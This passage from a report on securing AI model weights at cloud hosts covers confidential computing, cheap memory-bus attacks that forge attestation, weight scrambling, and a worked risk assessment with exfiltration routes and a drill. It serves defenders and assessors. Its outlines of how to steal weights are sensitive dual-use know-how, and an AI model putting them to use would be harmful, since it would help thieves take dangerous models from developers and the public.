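Protection also stops at the edge of a connected group of machines. Jain and colleagues note that a single server without confidential computing breaks the protection, and that NVIDIA's scheme does not encrypt traffic between racks. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that puts 72 accelerators inside one protected group. At 100 GB of weights per accelerator, the group could hold 7.2 TB, enough for a very large model. A host using Amazon's or Google's own accelerators would need to show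 equivalent protection for those chips, because NVIDIA's certificates and tests do not apply to them.

### The cost in speed

Companies have often left confidential computing off because it slows processing. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of a 10–20% delay and say that most models run without confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid tested newer hardware, a server with eight B200 accelerators and an Intel processor. They ran each test twice on the same machine, once with confidential computing on and once with it off.

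| Workload | Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 229 billion weights answering requests | Four accelerators, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| The same model | Eight accelerators, tuned software | About 3% |
| A model on one accelerator | Tuned and corrected software | Under 1% |
| A model on one accelerator | Software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Training | Eight accelerators | 10–13% |

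The large difference between tuned and untuned software comes mainly from the encrypted command channel. Encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second to each command sent to the accelerator, and some software sends nearly 200 separate commands to produce each word fragment. In a simplified test, bundling these commands reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Bundling cannot remove the delay from encrypting traffic between accelerators. That delay causes the slower training and also slows services that read long prompts and return short answers.

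For a model running on 10,000 accelerators, making up a 3% loss of throughput takes about 300 more accelerators, while making up a 35% loss takes about 5,400. If a host tested confidential computing with standard software and rejected it as too expensive, the slowdown it measured may have come from a fault it could fix.

Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, although NVIDIA advertises a similar result of up to 98% of normal performance. The study did not measure attestation time, start-up time or traffic between servers, and it assumed that the hardware was secure. The technology suits frozen weights better than weights in training because the loss of speed is smaller.

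### Physical attacks and the host's own staff

Since 2025, several research teams have defeated the isolation on Intel and AMD servers by attaching a device to the connection between the processor and its memory modules. The processors encrypt this memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so someone who watches the traffic can learn secrets from it. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory.

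In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the current type. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. From a fully updated Intel server, they extracted the key used to sign attestation reports, which let them sign false reports for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' explanation that NVIDIA's scheme relies on the processor's protected virtual machine.

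The manufacturers do not plan to fix this on existing chips. AMD says it will provide no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. AMD responded to an earlier kind of memory attack by adding a check when the server starts, and its attestation reports show whether the check ran. But a cheap device has since evaded checks of that kind (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026).

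*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also shows that stealing a chip's secrets does not always require physical access. It describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation from Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Anyone who holds that secret can make an outdated chip appear fully updated. A developer can respond by excluding all Milan processors from its key policy, but then it cannot use those servers.

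Using these attacks, a thief outside the host could buy a server, extract its signing key and use it to request the weight key. The manufacturer's certificate would be genuine, so a key service that accepted any genuine chip would release the weight key. The thief would still need the encrypted weight file, which a host might guard less carefully because it is encrypted. Hosts should therefore apply the same register and outbound traffic limits to encrypted copies as to unencrypted ones.

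The main defence is to release keys only to chips on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running the servers issue a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks this certificate alongside the manufacturer's, which added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. This check blocks a thief's fabricated key request even if the thief can forge reports, because the forged reports are still tied to a chip that is not on the list. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each works only with the company's own processors. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in external logs so that outsiders can notice additions.

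A list of approved machines does not stop the host's own staff. Sakurai excludes attackers who can touch the organisation's machines, but a dishonest technician can touch machines on the list. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online analysis, puts the attack time at 15 minutes and concludes that the data centre's physical security is the only remaining barrier. The equipment costs no more than the budget RAND assigns to amateurs, though using it takes more skill than RAND assumes they have.

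Chuang and colleagues advise users of confidential computing to make sure they trust their cloud provider. This removes much of the benefit for a developer that adopted the technology because it did not want to trust the provider's staff. Confidential computing is still worth having because a thief has to bring hardware into a particular building and work on a particular server, where cameras, locked racks and a second technician can help prevent the theft. Without it, an administrator, or an intruder using the administrator's account, might copy the weights remotely, perhaps from another country.

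The host can also treat an unplanned shutdown as a sign of possible tampering, because fitting a device between a processor and its memory normally requires switching the server off. If a server has gone offline without a matching repair record, the key service can withhold the key until two people have inspected the server. It can also raise an alarm if the same chip appears to request the key from two places. An assessor should count confidential computing as protection against remote administrators and other tenants, but judge the risk from technicians by these physical measures.

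### Scrambling the weights in accelerator memory

Jain and colleagues designed *CloakLM*, published in June 2026, to address the gap that confidential computing leaves in accelerator memory. Ordinary software puts each layer of a model in a continuous block of memory and loads the layers in order, so anyone who captures the raw contents can work out which weights belong where. *CloakLM* loads the layers in random order, scatters their pieces around the memory, and fills the idle capacity of the link to the accelerator with meaningless traffic. The model's software keeps track of where the pieces are.

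The researchers tested *CloakLM* on three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights. More than 90% of the memory ranges they examined were continuous with the usual layout, compared with under 3% with *CloakLM*. They then copied the accelerator's memory and tried to rebuild the model. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 GB with the usual layout but could not rebuild even 64 MB with *CloakLM*. The defence's extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. *CloakLM* did not slow the model's answers, but it added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to the startup time.

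A thief who has stolen the weights still has all of them and can spend much longer than eight hours trying to reassemble them. The researchers tested the defence against existing attacks, not against an attacker who knew how it worked and had adapted to it. They describe their goal as raising the thief's costs, not keeping the weights secret. For the attack that intercepts traffic, they simulated the equipment and used a small classifier instead of a language model.

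*CloakLM* also assumes that the host's operating system, virtual machine software and drivers are trustworthy, because an intruder who controls them can read the map of where the pieces are. It therefore cannot replace confidential computing for a developer worried about the host's administrators. The two could work together, with confidential computing keeping the host's software out and the scrambling hindering anyone who captures raw memory. However, the published tests cover *CloakLM* alone. Its low overhead makes it a reasonable extra measure on machines that lack hardware isolation, provided the assessor does not count it as encryption.

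### Hardware built to hold weights

Companies already keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in *hardware security modules*, sealed devices that use a key internally without revealing it. A host can protect the key that decrypts the weights this way. Protecting the weights themselves is much harder, because a key is a few dozen bytes, while an accelerator has to read gigabytes of weights for every fragment of text it produces. A secure module for weights would have to contain the accelerator or supply it with weights about as fast as its own memory does.

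Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their priorities for AI security and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. The module is still something to "design and build", so a host cannot yet claim it as a control.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes similar protections inside the accelerator, which would receive encrypted data, decrypt it only internally and re-encrypt it before the host could reach it. The accelerator would also hold its own identity and keys. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator isolates its own memory, so an attack on the server's main processor does not expose the weights. Until chips like that are on sale, a developer that cannot accept the risk from a host's technicians has to rely on guarded buildings or keep the model off that host.

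### Copies recorded now and read later

A thief can also copy encrypted weights today and wait for a way to read them. Hosts normally encrypt large files with AES, a cipher that uses one shared key, and known quantum methods would not break it at its longer key lengths. But many systems deliver the AES key using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which quantum computers could one day break, as Luqman and colleagues note. A thief who had copied the encrypted file and recorded the delivery of its key could then recover the weights.

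In December 2026, The Record reported that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Because the details are secret, an assessor cannot tell which recorded traffic is at risk or when someone might be able to read it. A cautious assessor would assume that any key sent using only RSA or elliptic curves will eventually become readable. That may not matter for a model that sorts insurance claims and will be obsolete in a few years, but it does matter for a model whose abilities would still be dangerous in twenty years.

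Before delivering such a model, the developer and host should switch to a *post-quantum* key exchange, which mathematicians expect to withstand quantum computers, or carry the key to the site on a physical device. AMD also signs its attestation reports with elliptic curves, so an attacker who broke that cryptography could forge them, but the forgeries would work only while a key service still accepted such reports. After a warning, the host can replace its signatures and re-encrypt its stored files, but neither step protects a transfer that a thief has already recorded.

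## How an assessment is carried out, with a worked example

An assessor has to use the routes, controls and gaps to reach a decision about a particular host. The usual sequence comes from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which has four steps: prepare the assessment, conduct it, communicate the results, and keep them up to date. NIST does not require a particular level of formality or detail, so assessments that follow the guide can differ greatly in depth.

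### Preparing the assessment

In an invented case, a developer has delivered a finished model to a host that runs it as a managed service in three regions: North, West and East. The model has a trillion weights and takes up 1 TB. The host has a FedRAMP Class C certification for North and a SOC 2 Type II report for North and West. East opened four months ago in a building that another company owns, and no auditor has covered it yet. The host also stores business files for thousands of ordinary customers.

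The developer hires an independent assessor to advise whether the weights should stay with their current host for another year. NIST recommends first settling the assessment's purpose, scope, assumptions and method, and the organisation's risk tolerance. The developer decides that an executive may accept a risk rated moderate or lower, but the host must fix anything rated high. Setting this limit beforehand keeps anyone from adjusting it to suit the result.

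The developer must also decide which attackers to consider. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. The developer in this example has committed to securing its weights against these attackers, so the assessor rates the host against RAND's OC3 class. The assessor's report will list attacks by leading states as an unassessed risk.

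The assessor then counts the copies. The host's register lists 103, which are 100 running copies and a master file in each of the three regions. A search for unexplained large files finds two more, a forgotten backup and a test copy that an engineer stored at half a byte per weight.

| Region | Running copies | Stored copies on the register | Stored copies missing from it | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
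| North | 50 | 1 | Backup, 1 TB | FedRAMP Class C, SOC 2 |
| West | 40 | 1 | None | SOC 2 |
| East | 10 | 1 | Test copy, 500 GB | None |

### Questionnaires and audit reports

Many assessments begin with a questionnaire, because it is cheap and covers many subjects. The one for AI services is the AI-CAIQ, which accompanies the AI Controls Matrix. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) describes questions about each control and a section where the host justifies its answers with evidence. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the Alliance recommends first identifying the AI systems to protect, then selecting the controls that fit the organisation's role, putting them in place, and checking them with the questionnaire.

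The output is a set of answers an assessor can compare between hosts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, an automated service will also score the completed questionnaire and add a badge to the host's public listing. A high score shows that the host gave good answers, but it doesn't show that they are true.

The main weakness is that the host describes itself, and even honest answers can mislead. The invented host answers "yes" when asked whether it restricts access to model files. That is true of the master files, but the employee who filled in the form had never heard of the test copy. The assessor learns more by asking, for each copy on the list, which key decrypts it and who can use that key.

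Audit reports are stronger evidence because someone outside the host has done some testing. The assessor needs the full report to see what was tested, since a certificate or summary leaves out the details. The assessor compares the systems, places and dates in the report with the list of copies, and reads every exception the auditor noted. A SOC 2 report can leave out the controls of the host's suppliers, so the assessor checks for those omissions too. The assessor then records which copies the outside evidence covers.

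In the invented case, the SOC 2 report covers the storage and login systems in North and West but not the engineers' development accounts. The audit period ended five months ago. The host's management supplies a letter saying that nothing important has changed since then, so for those months the assessor is again relying on the host's word.

This method is weak because an auditor may have tested a control but never tested it on the weights. A developer with enough bargaining power can ask for a wider audit next time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes extending an existing ISO 27001 or SOC 2 audit to cover AI.

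### Testing the controls

A control gap analysis starts with the controls that the weights need, here the SL3 measures, and checks the host against each one. NIST (2022) publishes procedures for testing the SP 800-53 controls in a companion volume, SP 800-53A. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts those procedures for companies that hold sensitive government information. It describes three methods: examining documents, settings and records; interviewing the people responsible; and testing a safeguard by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one.

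The two-person approval rule shows why an assessor may need documents, interviews and tests. In this invented example, the host's written policy requires a second person to approve any access to the weights, and the approval records look complete. In interviews, storage administrators explain that at night they sometimes open files first and request approval afterwards. The assessor then asks one administrator to open a dummy weight file alone, and it opens. The rule exists only in the system that tracks requests, and the storage system does not enforce it, so fourteen people could copy a master file without anyone's agreement.

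Ross and Pillitteri allow two results for each finding, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second covers both controls that may have failed and controls the assessor could not get enough information about. The assessor should record which case applies, because the host has to repair a failed control but may only need to supply better evidence for one that lacked information.

The choice of sample matters more for weights than for customer data. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* was written for an older edition of the catalogue but is still usable as a model. It describes three levels of coverage. A basic test uses a representative sample, a focused test adds items that are especially important to the question, and a comprehensive test uses a larger sample still. Customer data is spread across the host, so a representative sample will usually include machines that hold it. If the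 100 running copies of the weights occupy 200 of the host's 40,000 servers, a random sample of 60 servers has a 74% chance of including none of them. An assessment of weights therefore needs at least focused coverage, with the servers that hold the weights chosen by name.

NIST also advises testing controls in an order that lets earlier results inform later tests. In this example, the assessor checks the register of copies first, because a test of encryption or access is incomplete until the assessor knows which files to test.

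The output is a list of gaps. It presents each control separately, so it doesn't show how an attacker can combine several small gaps into one theft.

### Tracing the routes

The assessor looks for those combinations with *attack-path analysis*. They use the list of copies, the permissions of each account, the network connections and the known gaps to work out which sequences of steps would end with the weights outside the host. NIST recommends considering such scenarios because some weaknesses are exposed only after an attacker has exploited others.

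An assessor can start from an attacker, from the weights, or from known weaknesses. NIST warns that the choice of starting point can hide some risks, and suggests adding a second. Starting from a criminal with a stolen password leads the assessor to the development account in East. Starting from the master files leads to the 14 administrators, whom a search for outside intruders would have missed.

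The analysis of the invented host produces four routes:

- an outsider uses an engineer's stolen login to copy the test file;
- a storage administrator copies a master file;
- an intruder takes over a server that answers requests and sends the weights out over the network;
- a technician tampers with a server in East.

Published models of weight theft may cover only one such route. Brown and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker has already taken over a model server and cannot physically carry anything out, so their calculation applies to the third route but not to theft by a dishonest technician.

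The result can be no more accurate than the assessor's map of the host. An analysis done before the search for unexplained files would have missed the first route. Removing a route can also push attackers towards another. NIST calls this *threat shifting*, where attackers respond to a safeguard by changing their target, timing, resources or method. The assessor therefore has to repeat the analysis after each major fix.

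### Penetration tests and exfiltration drills

Penetration testers find out whether a suspected route works. They need an agreed starting point, a time limit, a description of the attacker they should imitate, and rules about what they must not touch. They report how far they got and whether the host's staff noticed. Their main limitation is time. A successful attempt proves that the route exists, but two weeks of failed attempts are weak evidence of safety because a criminal syndicate may spend months on one target.

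An *exfiltration drill* tests the last stage, in which the data leaves. FedRAMP lets the provider decide how often to hold one, whereas the Gouvernement du Québec's *Prévention de l'exfiltration* (2026) requires a test every year and after any significant change. A British rule for defence suppliers, reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires one at least every 12 months, and it must cover both authorised and covert channels.

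A drill differs from an automated compliance check. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* links 18 automated policies to the control against exfiltration, and one of them checks whether a disk encryption setting is on in every region. The setting is useful, but a host can pass the check without anyone trying to move a file out.

For the invented host, the testers create a 125 GB dummy file, the size of a trillion weights at one bit each. They fill it with random numbers, because software could compress a repetitive file and make the theft look easier than it would be. Using the real weights would risk the leak the drill is meant to prevent. A senior manager approves the drill, but the staff who monitor the network do not know about it.

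Using an engineer's login in East's development account, the testers send the file out at 20 MB a second. It takes an hour and 44 minutes, and no alarm sounds. They then try again from a server in North that answers requests. A limit on that machine holds them to about 1 GB a day, at which rate the whole file would take more than four months. The monitoring staff notice on the third day. The drill supports the host's claim that its answering servers are well protected, at least against a thief who takes over one of them and disguises the theft no better than the testers did.

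### What the host will not show

Large hosts usually share certificates, questionnaire answers and summaries of penetration tests, and they share full SOC 2 reports after the customer signs a confidentiality agreement. They seldom share raw logs, detailed reports of unfixed flaws, source code, building plans or the results of staff background checks. Logs contain other customers' activity, and a list of unfixed flaws would help a thief.

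Some evidence can stay with the host and still be useful. The assessor can read a report in the host's offices without taking a copy, watch an engineer search the logs, or choose which records the host will show. A leading developer can insist on such arrangements in its agreement, but an insurer with one small model probably can't, and has to choose between hosts on the evidence they offer everyone.

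For controls the assessor cannot see, a starting point is NIST's scale for the severity of a weakness, which reserves its lowest rating for cases in which a control is in place, somebody has assessed it, and it works. An unseen control therefore cannot earn that rating, but the assessor should not assume it is absent either, since a careful host may keep excellent protections secret. Instead, the assessor can give two ratings, one assuming that the control works and another assuming that it does not. The missing evidence matters only if the two ratings lead to different decisions, in which case the developer knows which evidence to press for.

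The assessor should take similar care with a host's statement that it has "no evidence" of a theft. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI corrected such a statement only on 10 November, almost five weeks after it began notifying customers. Such a statement is useful only if the host kept logs that would have recorded the copying and somebody has read them. The assessor should ask how far back the logs go and who could have altered them.

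### Rating the invented host

The table brings the evidence together. "Not established" means that the assessor could not see enough to judge.

| Control | What the host offered | What the assessor found | For customer data | For the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | Inventory of files | Two weight copies missing | Adequate | Gap |
| Approval to open files | Policy and approval records | 14 administrators can each act alone | Adequate, because logs would show whom to warn | Gap |
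| Encryption in storage | SOC 2 test results | Works, but the 14 administrators can use the keys | Adequate | Partial gap |
| Outbound traffic limits | Network settings | Effective on a server in North, absent from development accounts | Adequate, since those accounts hold no customer data | Gap |
| Isolation of running weights | Product description | No attestation reports | Not essential | Not established |
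| Security of buildings | SOC 2 report for North and West | Only the owner's certificate for East | Adequate | Not established for East |

To turn these findings into ratings, NIST suggests estimating how likely an attacker is to try each route within a stated period, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. One table in its guide combines the two into an overall likelihood, and another combines that likelihood with the impact to give a risk rating. Each scale runs from very low to very high. The assessor rates the impact of a theft of these weights as very high, because the loss would be severe for the developer and the model could help people cause serious harm.

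| Route | Likelihood of an attempt this year | Likelihood of success | Overall likelihood | Risk to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login, test copy | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |
| Administrator, master file | Low | Very high | Moderate | High |
| Intruder on an answering server | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Technician in East, if the building is as secure as North | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
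| Technician in East, if it is not | Low | High | Moderate | High |

Under the developer's rule, the host is not acceptable for the weights until it fixes the routes rated high, but it is acceptable for ordinary customer data. A leak of business files would have a moderate impact because the host could still limit the harm afterwards, so even the routes with a moderate likelihood produce only a moderate risk.

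That comparison also exposes a fault in the tables. When the impact is moderate, NIST's risk rating stays moderate even if a breach is almost certain, so a developer or customer following this rule could accept a host that loses data every month. A sensible buyer would add a separate limit on likelihood. Customers with medical records or defence plans should not use the moderate impact rating, because a breach of their data may have as high an impact as a breach of the weights.

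To close these routes, the host must delete the test copy and the forgotten backup, and prove that it has done so. It must make the storage system itself block any administrator acting alone, and cut the number of people who can approve access. Outbound limits have to cover every account that could hold weights, including development accounts, and the testers should then repeat the drill. The developer withdraws the weights from East until its own inspector has examined the building, so customers there will get slower answers until then. The host also has to provide attestation reports from the machines that run the model, or show that those machines have no isolation to attest.

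Deleting the test copy reduces the chance of success on the first route to very low, and enforcing approval reduces it to low on the second. Both risks fall from high to moderate. They do not fall further because, under NIST's table, a risk with an impact this severe is low only when its overall likelihood is very low. An executive at the developer still has to accept the remaining risk in writing.

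The assessor's report should give a reason beside every rating, so that another assessor can challenge it. It should also list the events that would make the findings out of date, such as a new region, a new file format, a change to the software that serves the model, or a break-in at the company that owns East's building. NIST's last step is to monitor for such changes and reassess whatever they affect. The developer usually won't need to repeat the whole assessment.

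### Estimating the loss in money

Ratings such as "moderate" are too coarse for some decisions. NIST pairs its ratings with scores from 0 to 100, but attacks scored 21 and 79 both count as moderate, and NIST says the scores are not probabilities in the statistical sense. An executive choosing between a $3 million fix and a $30 million one may want to know how much money each would save.

The best-known method for this is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), published by the standards body The Open Group. Analysts estimate how often attackers will try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much each success would cost. They give each estimate as a range, and a program draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges. The result is a distribution of possible yearly losses, which analysts can use to find the average loss or the chance of losing more than a given sum.

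A simpler version uses single figures. Suppose the invented host faces a 20% chance of a serious attempt in a year, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a theft would cost $1 billion. The chance of a theft is then 2% a year, and the expected loss is $20 million a year. If the fixes cut the chance of success to 2%, the expected loss falls to $4 million a year, so they would be worth buying if they cost less than $16 million a year.

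| Estimate | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst, before fixes | 20% | 10% | 2% | $20 million |
| First analyst, after fixes | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | $4 million |
| Second analyst, before fixes | 60% | 50% | 30% | $300 million |

A second analyst could assess the same host using a 60% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance of success, which gives $300 million. Both sets of inputs are defensible, since the first analyst gives most weight to the host's certificates and the lack of any publicly confirmed theft of a secret, finished model, while the second gives most weight to the break-ins at Fireworks and to the drill, in which nobody noticed the dummy file leaving. The fifteenfold difference between their answers comes entirely from the probabilities, because they agree on the size of the loss.

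A record of past thefts would normally settle such a dispute, but none exists for weights. Car insurers, by contrast, can price a policy using data on millions of past accidents. Even a clean history is weak evidence, because thefts may stay hidden. Suppose ten hosts had each held similar models for three years without a known theft. If only one theft in twenty became public, the chance of that clean record would be 97% on the first analyst's figures and 64% on the second's, so the record would hardly help in choosing between them.

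The figures still have some use, because each analyst has to state an assumption that a word like "moderate" would hide, and the results show which assumption matters most. NIST notes that this benefit shrinks when subjective judgements are buried in the calculation, and suggests reporting ranges instead of single values. For the invented host, the summary would give an expected loss before fixes of between $20 million and $300 million a year. If a fix is worth its price at the bottom of that range, the two analysts can agree to buy it without settling their dispute.

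Comparing fixes is safer than estimating the total, but the comparison can be wrong if attackers respond to a fix by changing routes, which is called threat shifting. If the fixes cut one route's chance of success from 10% to 2% and another route still has an 8% chance, a competent attacker will switch to it. On the first analyst's figures, the expected loss then falls only from $20 million to $16 million. The calculation should therefore use the easiest route that remains after the fixes.

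A yearly average also suits customer data better than weights. A host may suffer many small leaks of customer data, and the costs even out over time. Once a model's weights have been stolen, further thefts do little extra damage. The developer may therefore learn more from the chance of losing the model at some point during its useful life. Over five years, a 2% yearly chance of theft becomes about 10%, and a 30% yearly chance becomes about 83%.

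### Harm to people outside the agreement

The $1 billion in the example is the combined loss to the host and the developer. Suppose the host would bear only $50 million of it, in lost business and compensation, and the developer the rest. A fix that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 0.4% saves the host $0.8 million a year on average. If the fix costs $3 million a year, the host has no financial reason to pay for it, although the developer would save about $15 million a year. The developer can solve this by paying the host to make the fix.

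Payment between the two companies does not address harm to everyone else, which includes misuse of the stolen model and, as Gekker and colleagues warn, more intense international competition over AI. Suppose this harm would cost the public $4 billion on top of the companies' loss. The same reduction in risk would then save the public $64 million a year. If a stronger fix that achieves this reduction costs $30 million a year, the companies would not buy it, even jointly, because they would save only $16 million of the $80 million total.

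The method of assessment can hide this loss. FAIR measures losses to the organisation that commissions the analysis, so it counts harm to outsiders only if the organisation also loses by it, for example through lawsuits or fines. SP 800-30 also includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. NIST allows an assessor to report several values for one risk instead of a single total. For weights, the assessor should report the losses to the host, the developer and the public on separate lines, so that readers don't mistake a small loss to the host for a small risk.

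Nobody can estimate the public's share of the harm with much confidence, and critics can fairly object that an invented figure of several billion dollars would justify almost any expense. But leaving the line blank is worse, because readers will treat it as zero. One solution is to leave public harm out of the cost calculation and use it to set a minimum security standard. If a model could help people cause mass casualties, the developer decides which attackers any host must be able to withstand, and uses financial estimates only to choose among ways of meeting that standard. In the invented example, two-person approval would then be compulsory even if the first analyst could show that it cost the two companies more than it saved them.

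## What law and contracts require, and what reviews have found

A minimum standard for protecting weights can come from a law, a contract or a company's public promise. Most laws on advanced AI put the duty on the developer, even when a host owns the machines, so the developer has to write the host's share of the work into their contract.

### Laws on advanced AI

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires for weights | Who checks |
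|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | A published account of how they secure unreleased weights | The state attorney general |
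| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | A published safety framework | State authorities |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | A framework similar to California's | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies that volunteered | Depends on standards due by 31 January 2027 | Outside auditors whom the companies hire |

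The EU's AI Act bears most directly on hosting, because it covers the machines as well as the model. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign its security chapter must name the attackers they aim to stop, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. For unpublished weights, the code lists measures such as a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption, confidential computing and control of entry to data centres. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. They must also send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, such as a theft of weights.

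Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code as developers of their own models. Their signatures do not commit them to protecting models that other companies host with them.

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they prevent insiders and outsiders from transferring unreleased weights. The law does not set a minimum level of protection, so a developer with modest safeguards can comply by describing them accurately and following them. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights that nobody has published, but a developer could claim that a model sold to the public has been released.

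SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A spy agency could therefore copy a leading model and run it secretly without triggering this requirement.

New York's law largely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful those audits are for hosted weights will depend on whether auditors inspect the host's machines as well as the developer's offices.

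Reuters reported that month that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed under the White House accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Google and SpaceX also supply computing capacity to other developers, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest hosts, are not among the six. Until the minimum standards for internal controls are published, an assessor cannot tell whether they will cover weights that a company holds for someone else.

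### Duties that reach the host directly

These AI laws bind a cloud provider only for models it develops itself. Other laws cover its cloud services. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, for example, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and to warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The directive does not mention weights specifically, but they are among the data a provider must protect.

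NIS2 requires providers to tell customers about incidents likely to disrupt the service. Stealing weights does not disrupt it, so the developer may not learn of the theft. FedRAMP's reporting rules have a similar gap.

The developer's reporting deadlines generally start when it learns of an incident. If a host spends three weeks investigating before it tells the developer, the developer may still report on time, but the authorities will hear of the incident three weeks later. The contract therefore needs a deadline for the host to notify the developer, perhaps 24 hours after the host first reasonably suspects an incident. It should also let the developer's auditors inspect the machines and records, and require the host to impose the same terms on any company whose data centres it rents.

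### The withdrawn export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a short-lived rule that would have applied directly to data-centre operators. It mainly controlled exports of advanced chips, but companies would also have needed a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to most countries. The rule excluded weights that anyone could download and made exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies.

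The exceptions had security conditions. Operators that wanted general permission to put large numbers of advanced chips in foreign data centres had to meet requirements based on FedRAMP's high baseline, and sites that stored controlled weights faced further conditions. A host that ignored these rules would have risked losing its supply of chips, a stronger incentive than most contracts offer.

The main duties were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department said it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its staff not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with other countries. An assessor should not list the 2025 conditions as duties in force, and a developer planning to place weights abroad should check the current export regulations. Other American controls, including those on chips, did not depend on this rule.

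### What contracts and policies promise

Under its standard terms, a cloud provider promises little that is specific to weights. Amazon's general customer agreement commits AWS to reasonable measures to help customers secure their content. It also excludes liability for lost profits and, in most cases, limits AWS's liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous year. An insurer that pays $50,000 a year to host its model could therefore recover at most about that much. A leading developer pays far more, so its limit would be higher, but much of its loss from a theft would be lost profits, which the agreement excludes.

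Leading developers negotiate their own cloud agreements, which usually stay private, so the public has to rely mainly on developers' safety policies. The fullest public argument about a promise in such a policy concerns Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the protections the company applies as its models become more dangerous. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised strong protection for some models, under a standard called ASL-3, against groups including criminal hackers and corporate espionage teams. The standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

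That November, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold Anthropic's weights and develop competing models. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, the staff carrying it out would have extensive physical access to the machines. Habryka concluded that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage but probably could not.

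Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic representative said the policy did not cover the scenario because it excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that "insiders" naturally meant Anthropic's own employees. He thought most readers would assume the exclusion applied to 50 to 100 people, but that it would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the hosts with access to the relevant systems. The Anthropic representative doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

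The two sides were partly counting different things. A technician may have no permission to open the weight file but still be able to attach a device to the server that holds it. An assessor needs to know both how many people can open the file, which approval rules limit, and how many can physically reach the server, which locked racks limit.

Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within the next year. Others replied that it would be a serious crime and that a company caught doing it would lose far more than it could gain. These are good reasons to expect few thefts ordered by company leaders, but those risks do little to deter a technician who takes a bribe, and the same exclusion could cover that technician.

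The policy has since changed. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry reach RAND's SL4. Anthropic separates these recommendations from its own plans and says it cannot commit to them unilaterally and unconditionally. A developer that recommends SL4 has not promised that its hosts meet it.

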